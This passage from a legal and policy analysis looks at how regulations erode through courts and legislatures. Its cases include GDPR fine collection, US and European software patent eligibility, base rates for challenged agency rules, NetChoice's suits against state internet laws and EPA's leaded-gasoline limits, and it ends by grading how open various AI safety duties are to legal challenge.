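How far the law eroded depends on the starting point. In the White Castle example, the maximum penalty fell by more than 99.9 percent from its level under the *Cothron* ruling, but the fall from the original 2008 text is uncertain because nobody knew then how courts would count violations. The legislature sided with businesses largely because they had lost so badly in court. The duty to get consent and the right to sue without proving harm both survived.

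SB 53 also leaves open how to count violations, but its penalties go only to the state, so it's unlikely to produce a similar wave of suits. Enforcement by one official can be powerful but slow to begin. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's 2009 biometric law, and the state filed its first suit under it 13 years later, in 2022. The defendant, Meta, settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

### Appeals under the GDPR

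The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Companies mostly contest the size of a fine, the evidence and the procedure behind it. The duties the law imposes have held up well, and the EU's highest court has often read them broadly.

Collecting the fines has gone much worse. Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. By the start of 2026 it had imposed about €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Companies had appealed nearly all the large fines, and under Irish law the regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it.

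Procedural disputes can delay a ruling on the merits for years, as they did in WhatsApp's case. The Irish regulator first proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for failing to tell users clearly how it used their data. Other countries' regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which settles such disputes, told the Irish regulator to raise the amount. The regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. WhatsApp challenged the fine in Ireland and the Board's decision in the EU courts. In February 2026, almost four and a half years after the fine, the EU's highest court held that WhatsApp was entitled to bring its case against the Board and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the merits.

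Starting in April 2027, a regulation adopted in November 2025 will set deadlines for cross-border investigations, generally 12 to 15 months. It sets no deadline for the courts that hear appeals.

The GDPR's coverage and duties are intact, but its weak point is how much money regulators can collect. At 5 percent interest, a company that uses an appeal to postpone a €1.2 billion fine, the amount Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, saves about €60 million a year if the fine accrues no interest. Fines for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act should be less exposed to this kind of delay, because the European Commission imposes them itself. Under the EU treaties, an appeal against a Commission decision doesn't automatically suspend it, so a developer would normally have to pay or provide a bank guarantee during the case.

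## Software patents and the exclusion of abstract ideas

Patent applicants weakened the ban on patenting abstract ideas by describing their software, in one application after another, as a machine. They accepted the ban itself, whereas phone companies and websites weakened rules by asking courts to strike them down or read them narrowly.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows patents on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". The statute lists no exceptions, but the Supreme Court has long held that nobody can patent a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. An algorithm, the step-by-step procedure behind a piece of software, can count as an abstract idea because it is often just mathematics.

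Applicants define an invention in numbered sentences called claims, which an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) allows or rejects. An applicant whose claims are rejected can reword them and try again, or appeal to a board inside the office and then to a court. Thousands of software applications went through this process, and lawyers could copy wording that had worked. Large applicants, like Galanter's repeat players, could drop their weak cases and appeal the strong ones.

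### Three claims, 1972 to 1981

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary format to another. The first format stores each decimal digit separately, so 53 is 0101 0011, while in pure binary it is 110101. A person could do the conversion with pencil and paper, and the claim covered its use in any general-purpose computer. The Court reasoned that the formula had no substantial practical use outside computers, so a patent on the method would "wholly pre-empt" it. The Court left Congress to decide whether to extend patents to programs.

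The computer makers IBM, Honeywell and Burroughs filed briefs against the patent, while software companies such as Applied Data Research supported it. So the richest companies in the industry at first defended the exclusion. IBM had changed its view by 2014, when it warned the Court that ignoring the presence of a computer would endanger new kinds of computing.

In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the applicant claimed a way of updating an alarm limit, the reading at which a chemical plant warns its operators of a problem. Only the formula was new. The patent would have left other industries free to use it, but the Court refused the claim, reasoning that a competent drafter could attach a conventional final step to almost any formula.

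The claim in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) was for a method of curing synthetic rubber. A computer kept measuring the temperature in the mold, recalculated the curing time with a well-known equation, and opened the press at the right moment. The Court allowed the claim 5–4 because, taken as a whole, it described a way of making rubber.

The claims in both Flook and Diehr used a formula to help run an industrial process, but the one in Flook ended with calculating a number, while the one in Diehr ended with opening a press. Patent lawyers could see from this difference how to word software claims. *Drafting Patent Applications* (1991), a guide to writing such claims, summarized Diehr as allowing patents on computer-related inventions "when properly disclosed and claimed".

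### A specialized court and a claim with two readings

C4IP, which campaigns for stronger patents, writes in *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* (2026) that Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 1982 to make patent law more expert and more uniform. The new court replaced a patent appeals court that had sided with the applicants in *Benson*, *Flook* and *Diehr*.

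After Diehr, the Supreme Court didn't rule on the abstract-ideas exclusion again for 29 years. The Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from the whole country, so regional appeals courts could no longer disagree about software patents. A disagreement between appeals courts brought Vermont's prescription-records law before the Supreme Court.

Appeals from the USPTO were also one-sided. The judges in the Federal Circuit's *In re Alappat* (1994) noted that the statute let applicants appeal the board's decisions but gave the head of the office no such right. If the board allowed claims it should have rejected, a court would normally find out only if the patent's owner later got into a dispute with another company.

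Alappat's invention smoothed the picture on an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws an electrical signal as a line on a screen. Steep lines look jagged on a grid of pixels, so the invention dimmed each pixel according to its distance from the line. In the application's example, two neighboring points on the line are 7 rows apart and a pixel is 2 rows from one of them. The pixel's brightness is (1 − 2/7) × 15, or about 11 on a scale from 0 to 15.

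The applicants claimed a "rasterizer," a device made up of four "means" for doing the steps of this arithmetic, though they could have claimed the steps as a method. The USPTO's board and the court interpreted the claim's wording differently.

| Part of the claim | The board's reading | The court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A rasterizer | A method | A machine |
| Means for determining the vertical distance between two points | Any way of calculating it | An arithmetic circuit or equivalent |
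| Means for determining the height of a row of pixels | Any way of calculating it | An arithmetic circuit or equivalent |
| Means for normalizing the two values | Any way of rescaling them | A pair of circuits that shift binary digits, or equivalents |
| Means for outputting the brightness | Any way of calculating it | A memory chip or equivalent |
| Result | Rejected as a mathematical algorithm | Allowed |

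The court relied on a section of the Patent Act under which "means for" covers the equipment described in the application and its equivalents. Engineers already knew all the components. Alappat also admitted that the claim would cover an ordinary computer running the right program, but the court said that programming such a computer makes it a new machine. By that reasoning, a lawyer could probably have made Benson's number conversion patentable by claiming a computer programmed to do it.

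Chief Judge Archer objected that putting mathematics in a computer shouldn't make it patentable, just as recording music on a compact disc doesn't make the music patentable. Marger, Johnson, McCollom & Stolowitz, the law firm that had won the case, was delighted. In its *Summary of In Re Alappat* (1994), sent out a month after the ruling, the firm explained that software could now be patented "provided careful drafting" presented the invention as more than a formula.

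The USPTO had tried hard to defend the exclusion. When a three-member panel of its board allowed Alappat's claim, the head of the office convened a new panel of eight by adding himself and four other senior officials, and the five newcomers outvoted the original three. The Federal Circuit held that the head of the office could lawfully pick a panel that he "knows or hopes will render the decision he desires", but reversed the panel's decision.

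### How far the exclusion fell

*State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998) extended the machine argument to finance. Signature had a patent on software for "hub-and-spoke" mutual funds. American Banker's *State Street Lawsuit Challenges Signature's Fund Software Patent* explains that several fund families in this structure share one central pool of investments. State Street, a Boston bank, asked a federal court to declare the patent invalid, and the judge did so without a trial. The Federal Circuit reversed. The claim was for a data processing system, and the court held that calculating a share price was a "useful, concrete and tangible result", a test it took from *Alappat*.

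Two years later, the patent lawyer Alter (2000) summed up the new position for other lawyers in *The Effects of State Street* as "Virtually anything is patentable". The exclusion still existed, because Congress hadn't amended Section 101 and the Supreme Court hadn't overruled Benson, but a competent drafter could usually avoid it.

The Federal Circuit began to narrow patent eligibility in 2008, when it dropped the State Street test in a case about a method of hedging price risk in energy trading. It now required a process to use a particular machine or transform something physical. In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected the hedging claim as an abstract idea and held that the machine-or-transformation test was only a useful clue to whether a process could be patented.

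Four years later, in *Alice Corp. Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt directly with redrafting. Alice Corporation had patented a way of reducing settlement risk, the risk that only one side of a deal pays. An intermediary keeps "shadow" accounts for both parties and allows a payment only if there is enough money to cover it. Alice claimed the idea as a method, a computer system, and a storage medium holding the program.

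Under the U.S. Supreme Court's two-step test, a judge first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge asks whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept", and a generic computer doesn't count as one. All nine justices agreed that every form of the claim failed. At the Federal Circuit, four judges had wanted to allow the system claims even though the method claims failed, according to the patent law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner. The Supreme Court found the two kinds of claim "no different in substance" and warned against letting eligibility "depend simply on the draftsman's art".

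### Invalidation rates after Alice

The Federal Circuit, which had earlier made software easier to patent, then applied the new test strictly. IPWatchdog's *Lessons From a Quantitative Analysis of the Federal Circuit's Section 101 Decisions* (2020) reports that 78.8 percent of the court's decisions in the six years after Alice went against the patent and 19.7 percent went in its favor. The rest needed more facts. Among the claims that reached the test's second step, judges found an inventive concept in 3.6 percent.

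These rates describe appeals, not software patents in general. Defendants are most likely to raise the issue against vague patents, and most patents never come before a judge. But the change was too sudden for this selection to explain all of it.

Amy Semet, a law professor, studied 14,000 AI patents that reached litigation between 2000 and 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *On Eve of Eligibility Hearing, Study Shows Significantly Higher Rates* (2026), she found that these patents weren't especially likely to fail as ineligible before *Alice*, but afterwards they did so significantly more often than other patents. The gap remained when she excluded software and telecommunications patents.

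People still disagree about whether the Court restored a sound limit or created a bad one. Lee (2026), answering questions from the Senate Judiciary Committee, cites an estimate that suits by companies that mainly assert patents cost businesses nearly $30 billion a year before Alice. Courts can usually decide eligibility early, which spares defendants much of the cost of a full case. C4IP replies that the test is so unclear that Federal Circuit judges have described themselves as "at a loss". However, Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court's Patent Drought Leaves Key Debates Unresolved* mentions an academic study that found courts apply the test predictably.

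### Partial loosening since 2016

In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), the Federal Circuit upheld a patent on a new kind of database table because it improved how the computer itself worked. Two years later, in *Berkheimer v. HP*, it held that whether a technique was already routine can be a question of fact. Judges then found it harder to throw out some patents before seeing evidence.

Applicants now write their claims to fit these decisions. Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* (2025) advises them to "draft like a technologist" and to specify a model's architecture or training method. In the 1990s, applicants could succeed by adding the word "computer" to a claim, which barely narrowed it. Limiting a claim to one training method is less of an evasion, because it leaves competitors free to use others.

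In April 2025, the Federal Circuit struck down the patents in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, which covered using machine learning to schedule live events and plan television broadcasts. The court found that the patents applied established machine learning methods to new data without improving the methods. The USPTO took a more permissive approach in August, when it told examiners not to reject claims in close cases.

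A month later, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a USPTO panel revived a Google application that the office's board had rejected. The invention trains a model on a series of tasks while avoiding catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skill at earlier tasks. The panel agreed that the claim included mathematics but found that it improved the model's operation. Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, then added the decision to the examiners' manual. IPWatchdog's *Squires' Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025) lists the USPTO's director, John Squires, among the three panel members. An earlier head of the office had also joined a panel in 1992, in that case to reject Alappat's claim.

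The USPTO's guidance doesn't bind the courts. In February 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that an AI-related patent asserted against Amazon's Alexa was invalid (Lidgett, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Won't Revive AI Patent After Alice Invalidation*). In May, the Supreme Court declined to hear USAA's bid to save mobile check-deposit patents that had produced $222.9 million in verdicts (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents*). It refused two more petitions on November 16 (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). An applicant can therefore get an AI patent more easily than before and still lose it in court.

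The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, a Senate bill, would replace the judge-made exceptions with a statutory list. It would still exclude processes that are substantially economic or social, but Holland & Knight notes that it could allow those that cannot practically be performed without a machine. That wording might revive the arguments of the 1990s. The bill had its first hearing before the full Judiciary Committee in July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026), and it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

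### Computer programs "as such" in Europe

The European Patent Convention lists what cannot be patented, including mathematical methods and computer programs, but it excludes them only "as such". In *Vicom* (1986), an applicant first claimed a method of filtering an array of numbers, which examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) refused as mathematics. The applicant then limited the claim to processing images, and an EPO appeal board accepted it as a technical process.

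Later boards went much further and adopted the "any hardware" approach, under which a claim escapes the exclusion if it involves any physical equipment, however ordinary. The EPO's highest board endorsed this approach in *G 1/19* (2021), a case about simulating how crowds move through a building.

European drafters can get past the exclusion by changing a claim's wording, but they gain little because the EPO also asks whether the invention is a real advance. Since its *Comvik* decision in 2002, it has counted only features that contribute to solving a technical problem. A business idea that runs on an ordinary computer usually fails this test, even though it avoids the exclusion.

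British courts used a stricter first test for almost 20 years, until the UK Supreme Court adopted the "any hardware" approach in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The company wanted a patent on a system that uses a neural network to recommend music or other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The court held unanimously that a neural network is a computer program, whatever equipment it runs on. It also held that the claim wasn't for a program as such, because the network needs hardware.

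The company hasn't won its patent yet. The court called the hardware test a "very low" hurdle and sent the application back to the UK patent office, which must now filter out the features that don't contribute to the invention's technical character. Nobody had applied that step in the UK before, so it's too early to tell whether more software patents will survive there. Anyone who looked only at the hardware test would probably overstate how much the exclusion had eroded.

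### Rewording and reversal under AI laws

AI developers may have more room than patent applicants to avoid a rule by changing how they describe their work. An examiner reads every patent claim before allowing it, and the public can read the claim afterwards. Under the state AI laws, a developer decides for itself whether its model or incident fits the statute's definition, and if it decides the law doesn't apply, there may be no document for anyone to check. A numerical threshold is harder to avoid through rewording than the term "abstract idea", though a developer can still change how it trains a model or counts what the threshold measures. Courts could limit such rewording by treating two descriptions of the same thing alike, as the Supreme Court did in Alice.

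The patent cases also show that a higher court can restore a rule after it has lost most of its force. The Supreme Court took 16 years to do so after State Street and 20 after Alappat. By contrast, it restored the FCC's pricing rules for network sharing in a little over two years. When the Court restored the patent rule in Alice, it didn't cancel existing patents. Someone had to challenge each one separately, and until then its owner could keep demanding license fees.

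Banks and technology companies paid for those challenges because they faced large damages. An AI safety duty mostly protects the public, and under the current state laws only an attorney general can sue for penalties, so a weakened duty would have fewer well-funded defenders. A five-year forecast should give only a small chance to a reversal like Alice, but a 20-year forecast should allow for one. AI developers replace their models so often that a duty restored after 16 years would not have applied to many generations of them.

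## How often challenged rules fall

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. Base rates can correct the impression left by the histories of phone networks, privacy law and software patents, which are well known partly because courts changed so much in each. A forecaster who had read only those three histories would probably expect most challenged rules to fall. Researchers have calculated several base rates for federal agency rules, but state internet laws offer far fewer cases to count.

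### How often anyone sues

In *Litigating EPA Rules*, Coglianese and Walters (2020) compared fifty years of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules with the court decisions about them and found that courts had reviewed only a modest share. For decades, lawyers and scholars had repeated that 80 percent of the agency's rules ended up in court. That figure, which Coglianese and Walters call "a back-of-the-envelope hunch", came from William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency.

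Coglianese had earlier put the real figure at about one in four, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998). He also checked whether negotiating a rule in advance with the affected groups prevents lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) reports that 6 of the 12 rules EPA had negotiated this way were still challenged in court. The sample is tiny, but it gives no support to the idea that consultation keeps a rule out of court. The rate is much lower for some kinds of rule. The law professor Wendy Wagner examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that courts had reviewed only 8 percent of them.

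Expensive rules attract more suits. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers all 1,870 "major" federal rules issued between 1996 and the end of the first Trump administration. Most major rules have an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Challengers sued over 397 of them, or 21 percent. The rate was 18 percent for Department of Health and Human Services rules and 76 percent for EPA rules. Ruckelshaus was therefore far off about EPA rules in general but nearly right about the major ones, which may be why so many people believed him.

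### How often agencies win

Courts issued at least one opinion on 320 of the 397 challenged rules, and 49 percent of the 320 survived completely. The share fell from 63 percent for Clinton administration rules to 31 percent for first Trump administration rules. For Biden's rules through 2023 it was 40.7 percent, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity's *Biden Rules Through 2023* (2024), though many of those cases were still open.

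These figures imply that about 163 of the 1,870 major rules, or 9 percent, lost at least partly in court. A forecaster estimating the chance that a new major rule will lose in court should start near that rate, or closer to 50 percent if someone has already sued and the case seems likely to reach a ruling.

An agency's win rate depends heavily on how a win is defined. EPA's major rules survived intact only 36 percent of the time. But courts often rejected one part of an EPA rule and kept the rest, or told the agency to fix a rule while leaving it in force. When Dimenstein and colleagues gave EPA credit for these mixed results, its win rate rose to 62 percent.

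A count by the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, has the same problem. It covers 69 D.C. Circuit cases about EPA, of which the agency won 23, or 33 percent. In nine of the rest, the court dismissed the challenge without deciding whether the rule was valid. Leaving those nine out raises EPA's rate to 38 percent. Counting them as wins, which makes sense if the question is whether the rule stayed in force, raises it to 46 percent.

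Agencies usually do better in studies that count legal interpretations instead of whole rules. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, covers 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. The courts upheld 71 percent. Agencies did almost 25 percentage points better when judges applied Chevron deference than when they didn't, which suggests that losing the doctrine should hurt agencies badly.

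In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to classify the outcomes in a collection of about 500,000 published federal decisions. From 1920 to 2020, appeals courts accepted an agency's reading of a statute 58 percent of the time on average. He found no consistent sign that agencies won more often after the Supreme Court told judges to defer to them.

Agencies may have reacted to deference by taking bigger risks. Stiglitz explains how with a simple model in which an agency chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and judges' tolerance for boldness is spread evenly over the same scale. The agency values a bolder reading more but gets nothing if it loses in court. Its best choice is 0.5, which half the judges would accept.

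Now suppose a new doctrine makes every judge tolerate 0.2 more. If the agency kept the same reading, it would win 70 percent of the time. But it does better on average by moving its reading to 0.6 and winning 60 percent of the time. The bolder rule uses up half the extra deference, so win rates alone show only half the doctrine's effect.

After courts stop deferring to an agency, it will probably write more cautious rules, so its win rate will fall less than it would if the agency kept writing the same kind of rules.

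### Counts since Loper Bright

Two early counts of decisions since the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in June 2024 seem to contradict each other. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months. Judges accepted the agency's reading of the statute in 52 of them, or 57 percent. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covers the first six months, when 6 decisions fully upheld a new rule and 31 suspended one, canceled it or sent it back, a failure rate of 84 percent.

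The two studies counted different things. Goodwin and Holm counted a win whenever the court agreed with the agency about the statute, even if the rule then fell for another reason. Their cases also covered much more than new rules. Craig's 37 decisions all came from direct challenges to new rules. Temporary orders blocking a rule counted as failures, and several decisions could concern the same rule, so one rule blocked by five courts would add five failures. Craig also thinks many of these rules would have been vulnerable under the old doctrine. In the same six months, courts upheld 71 percent of agency orders, such as permits and penalties.

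In Goodwin and Holm's count, agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the judge decided that Congress had meant to give the agency discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which the judge thought the statute had one clear meaning. This difference may be their most useful finding. The researchers work for a group that favors strong regulation, and 18 cases aren't many, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

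| Sample | Period | How often the agency won | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 major rules with at least one court opinion | 1996 to early 2021 | 49% | Any partial loss counts as a loss |
| 1,558 interpretations of statutes | 2003–2013 | 71% | Covers only decisions that cited Chevron |
| Published appeals court decisions on agencies' readings of statutes | 1920–2020 | 58% | Language models classified the outcomes |
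| 91 lower-court decisions | 14 months from June 2024 | 57% | The rule could still fall for another reason |
| 37 decisions on new rules | June to December 2024 | 16% | Counts some rules several times and includes temporary orders |

### What happens after the ruling

An agency that loses in court can often try again. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers eventually got major changes in about 40 percent of them. The cases are from the 1980s and include decisions about individual parties as well as rules, but the figure suggests that a forecaster shouldn't treat every remand as a lasting loss for the agency. If challengers win at least in part against half of the rules they challenge, and 40 percent of those wins lead to major changes, then about a fifth of challenged rules change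 in a major way.

That calculation is rough, because a court that cancels a rule does more damage than one that only asks for better reasons. An agency may also give up. In Wagner's sample, environmental groups sued over the air pollution rules to get stricter ones, and they won nearly all their suits. But EPA mostly ignored or limited the rulings and didn't replace the rules that courts had canceled, so the groups sometimes ended up with no rule at all.

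Rules that win in court tend to last. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack studied regulations that the D.C. Circuit upheld under Chevron between 2004 and 2024, and Vanderbilt Law School reports that agencies rarely reversed their position afterwards. The 2015 net neutrality rules, which the FCC repealed soon after winning in court, were therefore unusual.

### Business and free speech in court

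Counts of agency cases are weak evidence about constitutional challenges to statutes such as the state AI laws. Supreme Court results look worse for regulators, but they predict trial court rulings poorly because the Court chooses its cases and usually takes one to reverse the decision below. In *A Century of Business in the Supreme Court* (2022), Lee Epstein and Mitu Gulati counted cases from 1920 to 2020 between a business and a non-business party. Businesses won about 63 percent under Chief Justice Roberts, a higher share than under any earlier chief justice in that period.

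Companies also rely on free speech arguments more than they used to. John Coates found in *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment* (2015) that businesses and trade groups benefited from nearly half of First Amendment challenges. That share shows that companies use the argument often, but it isn't a success rate and could rise even while they were losing more often.

### NetChoice's record

NetChoice has challenged more state internet laws than anyone else, so its cases are the closest we have to a base rate for state technology statutes. By late 2024 it had filed 10 suits, mostly over social media and children's safety, and won temporary injunctions in nine, according to LexisNexis. Based on that count, a forecaster might have given a new state internet law a 10 percent chance of surviving.

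Between August 2025 and October 2026, higher courts acted on at least six injunctions that NetChoice had won and left only one fully intact.

| State law | In the trial court | On appeal |
|---|---|---|
| California's design code | Blocked in 2023 and again in 2025 | Partly restored in March 2026 |
| Mississippi's age checks | Blocked twice | In force since 2025 while the case continues |
| Ohio's parental consent rule | Permanently blocked in April 2025 | Restored in June 2026; NetChoice asked for a rehearing |
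| Texas's monitoring and filtering rule | Blocked | Still blocked after a July 2026 ruling |
| Florida's limits on children's accounts | Blocked in 2025 | In force since later in 2025, when the appeals court suspended the injunction; injunction reversed in October 2026 |
| Georgia's age checks | Blocked in 2025 | Restored in October 2026 |

The laws in the first four rows were already in court when LexisNexis published its count. The Florida and Georgia injunctions came later. These six aren't all of NetChoice's appeals, and it has won others. NetChoice (2025) reports a Fourth Circuit victory over a Maryland law that barred companies from telling customers that a tax had raised their prices. MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee law.

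Some of these reversals reflect weaknesses in NetChoice's case more than the strength of the law. In Ohio, the Sixth Circuit held partly that NetChoice wasn't the right party to defend the rights of children who use its members' websites, so a teenager who sued might do better (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026)). When the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The Eleventh Circuit's Florida ruling was a clearer win for the state, because the judges found the law likely constitutional (MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026)).

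The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas injunction for a different reason, holding that Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act preempts the state's rule, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (2026). It vacated a student group's separate injunction against the same law because the group lacked standing.

NetChoice still wins often in trial courts. Judges permanently blocked a Louisiana law in December 2025 and stopped Arkansas from enforcing a rewritten age-check law in April 2026. Arkansas's rewrite is typical. Bloomberg Law's *Ups and Downs for Child Online Privacy Patchwork YTD* (2025) found that many states amend a challenged law instead of giving it up. On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring websites to display state-written warnings (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

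If NetChoice sues over such a law, an early injunction is therefore likely, but a permanent loss is much less certain. Even an injunction that a higher court later reverses can delay a law for a long time. Ohio's law was due to take effect in January 2024, and courts kept it blocked until the Sixth Circuit ruled about 29 months later. That delay is a large loss on the scorecard's fifth measure, even though the state successfully defended the law.

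### How long statutes last

Legislators can also weaken a statute by changing it. Political scientists study this with hazard rates, the probability that a rule that has survived so far is lost or cut back in the next period. If the rate is a steady 5 percent a year, 77 percent of rules last five years and 60 percent last ten.

Laws don't change at a steady rate. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that how soon Congress amends a major law depends on political conditions both when the law passed and afterwards. Jordan Ragusa's *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) examines repeals of landmark federal laws between 1951 and 2006.

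Neither study measures erosion directly, since an amendment can make a law stricter and a count of repeals misses laws that Congress narrows without repealing. Landmark federal laws are also harder to change than most state laws. Florida, for example, narrowed its law on automated sales calls only two years after passing it.

### Which cases get counted

Nobody sued over 79 percent of the major rules, and the unchallenged ones probably differ from the rest. Companies have little reason to fight a rule that costs them nothing or that a court would obviously uphold. If every major rule had gone to court, the share that survived completely could have been anywhere from 8 percent, if every rule without a court opinion had lost, to 91 percent, if all of them had won. The true share is probably nearer the top of that range, but we can't tell how near from these data.

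Stiglitz also uses bounds of this kind and expects them to be narrow because he assumes challengers take almost every important rule to court. He relies partly on the old 80 percent figure, which he describes as the result of an internal EPA audit. Judging by the count of major rules, his assumption seems wrong for most agencies, though it may hold for EPA's biggest rules.

Cases that end without a ruling cause a similar problem. Of the 397 challenged major rules, 77 never got a court opinion. The challengers may have dropped those cases, or the agency may have settled by promising to weaken the rule. The share of challenged rules that lost something is 41 percent if all 77 survived intact and 60 percent if all 77 were weakened. Leaving these cases out would miss any settlements that weakened a rule, which are part of the erosion a forecaster wants to find.

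Challengers also choose where to sue. Opponents of the Clinton administration's major rules filed over half their challenges in the D.C. Circuit. For Biden's rules through 2023, 37.8 percent of first filings went to the Fifth Circuit or the trial courts below it, and the four federal trial courts in Texas received more than a quarter. Agencies' win rate could therefore fall because they are writing weaker rules, or only because challengers have found friendlier judges.

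The FCC's challenged major rules survived completely almost three-quarters of the time, about twice EPA's rate. The agency's record seems worse than that because people remember the many famous cases it lost over network sharing and net neutrality, which involved very important rules. The importance of those rules is some reason to expect an ambitious AI rule to do worse than the average FCC rule, but not to assume it will repeat the history of network sharing.

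### Leaded gasoline

EPA's limits on lead in gasoline are a useful comparison because they became stricter even though companies fought them for years. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. In 1973 EPA ordered them to cut it in stages. The Clean Air Act let the agency control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers sued, arguing that EPA had to prove that lead from car exhaust, rather than from paint or food, caused actual harm.

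The manufacturers won at first, when a panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule 2–1. The full court then reheard the case and, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), upheld the rule 5–4. The majority read "endanger" to mean a significant risk, so the agency could act before anyone had proved the harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 1977 Congress rewrote the provision to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, which took away the manufacturers' best argument.

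The dispute continued at EPA, which pushed back one of its deadlines. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits, but tightened them after strong public criticism and new health data. Small refiners sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the new rules in 1983. EPA then cut the limit to 0.1 grams per gallon starting in 1986, and Congress banned leaded fuel for road vehicles as of 1996.

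EPA had advantages that the FCC lacked in defending network sharing. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began installing in most new cars in 1975 to meet other pollution limits. Those cars needed unleaded fuel, so the market for leaded gasoline shrank every year regardless of what the courts did, and carmakers, a very rich industry, wanted every gas station to sell unleaded. EPA's rule also set its limit in grams of lead per gallon, so the agency had no word like "impair" to keep redefining. Refiners that cut lead early could sell credits to slower ones, which made the later limits cheaper to meet.

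The evidence also got stronger while the rule was in force. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded gasoline use. An agency can rarely show such a clear result so soon, and a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may never produce one.

It's hard to tell which of these advantages mattered most, because all of them were present in one case. Luck also played a part, since the manufacturers would have won if one judge had switched sides in 1976. The limits on leaded gasoline might then have become a standard example of a safety rule that industry defeated in court.

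## Which AI safety duties are most open to challenge

Manufacturers of leaded gasoline fought the EPA over scientific evidence and the wording of the Clean Air Act. AI developers can also argue that a safety duty violates their right to free speech, because many of these duties govern what a developer must write or what its model may say. The strength of that argument depends on the duty. A judge who thinks a state can't make a company publish opinions about catastrophe may still let the state require accident reports.

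The state laws already require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and Illinois adds audits. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which the rules would bind. Under his proposal, developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. The company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models. The government could also block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this "something close to a license to train".

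The table below lists the duties from most to least open to challenge. Courts have ruled on few of these duties as applied to AI, so the grades are estimates based mostly on cases about other products.

| Duty | Likeliest ground of attack | Best defense | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on model outputs | The law restricts speech because of its content | It covers only a narrow class of dangerous instructions | High; moderate if narrow |
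| Publishing risk judgments | The law compels opinions on a disputed subject | Developers only describe policies they already have | High |
| Government power to block training | The agency lacks clear authority, or a state is controlling work done elsewhere | A new federal statute grants the power and sets criteria | High for a state or under an old statute; moderate under a new federal one |
| Testing before release | Developers need official permission to speak | The tests concern what the model can do, and officials must decide quickly | Moderate |
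| Third-party audits | Auditors expose trade secrets or conduct an unreasonable search | Auditors keep secrets, and a judge can review their demands | Moderate |
| Publishing facts | The law compels speech or reveals trade secrets | The facts help customers, and developers can redact secrets | Low to moderate |
| Reporting incidents to a regulator | The definition of an incident is vague | Reports are factual and confidential, with numerical triggers | Low |

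### Why judgments are more exposed than facts

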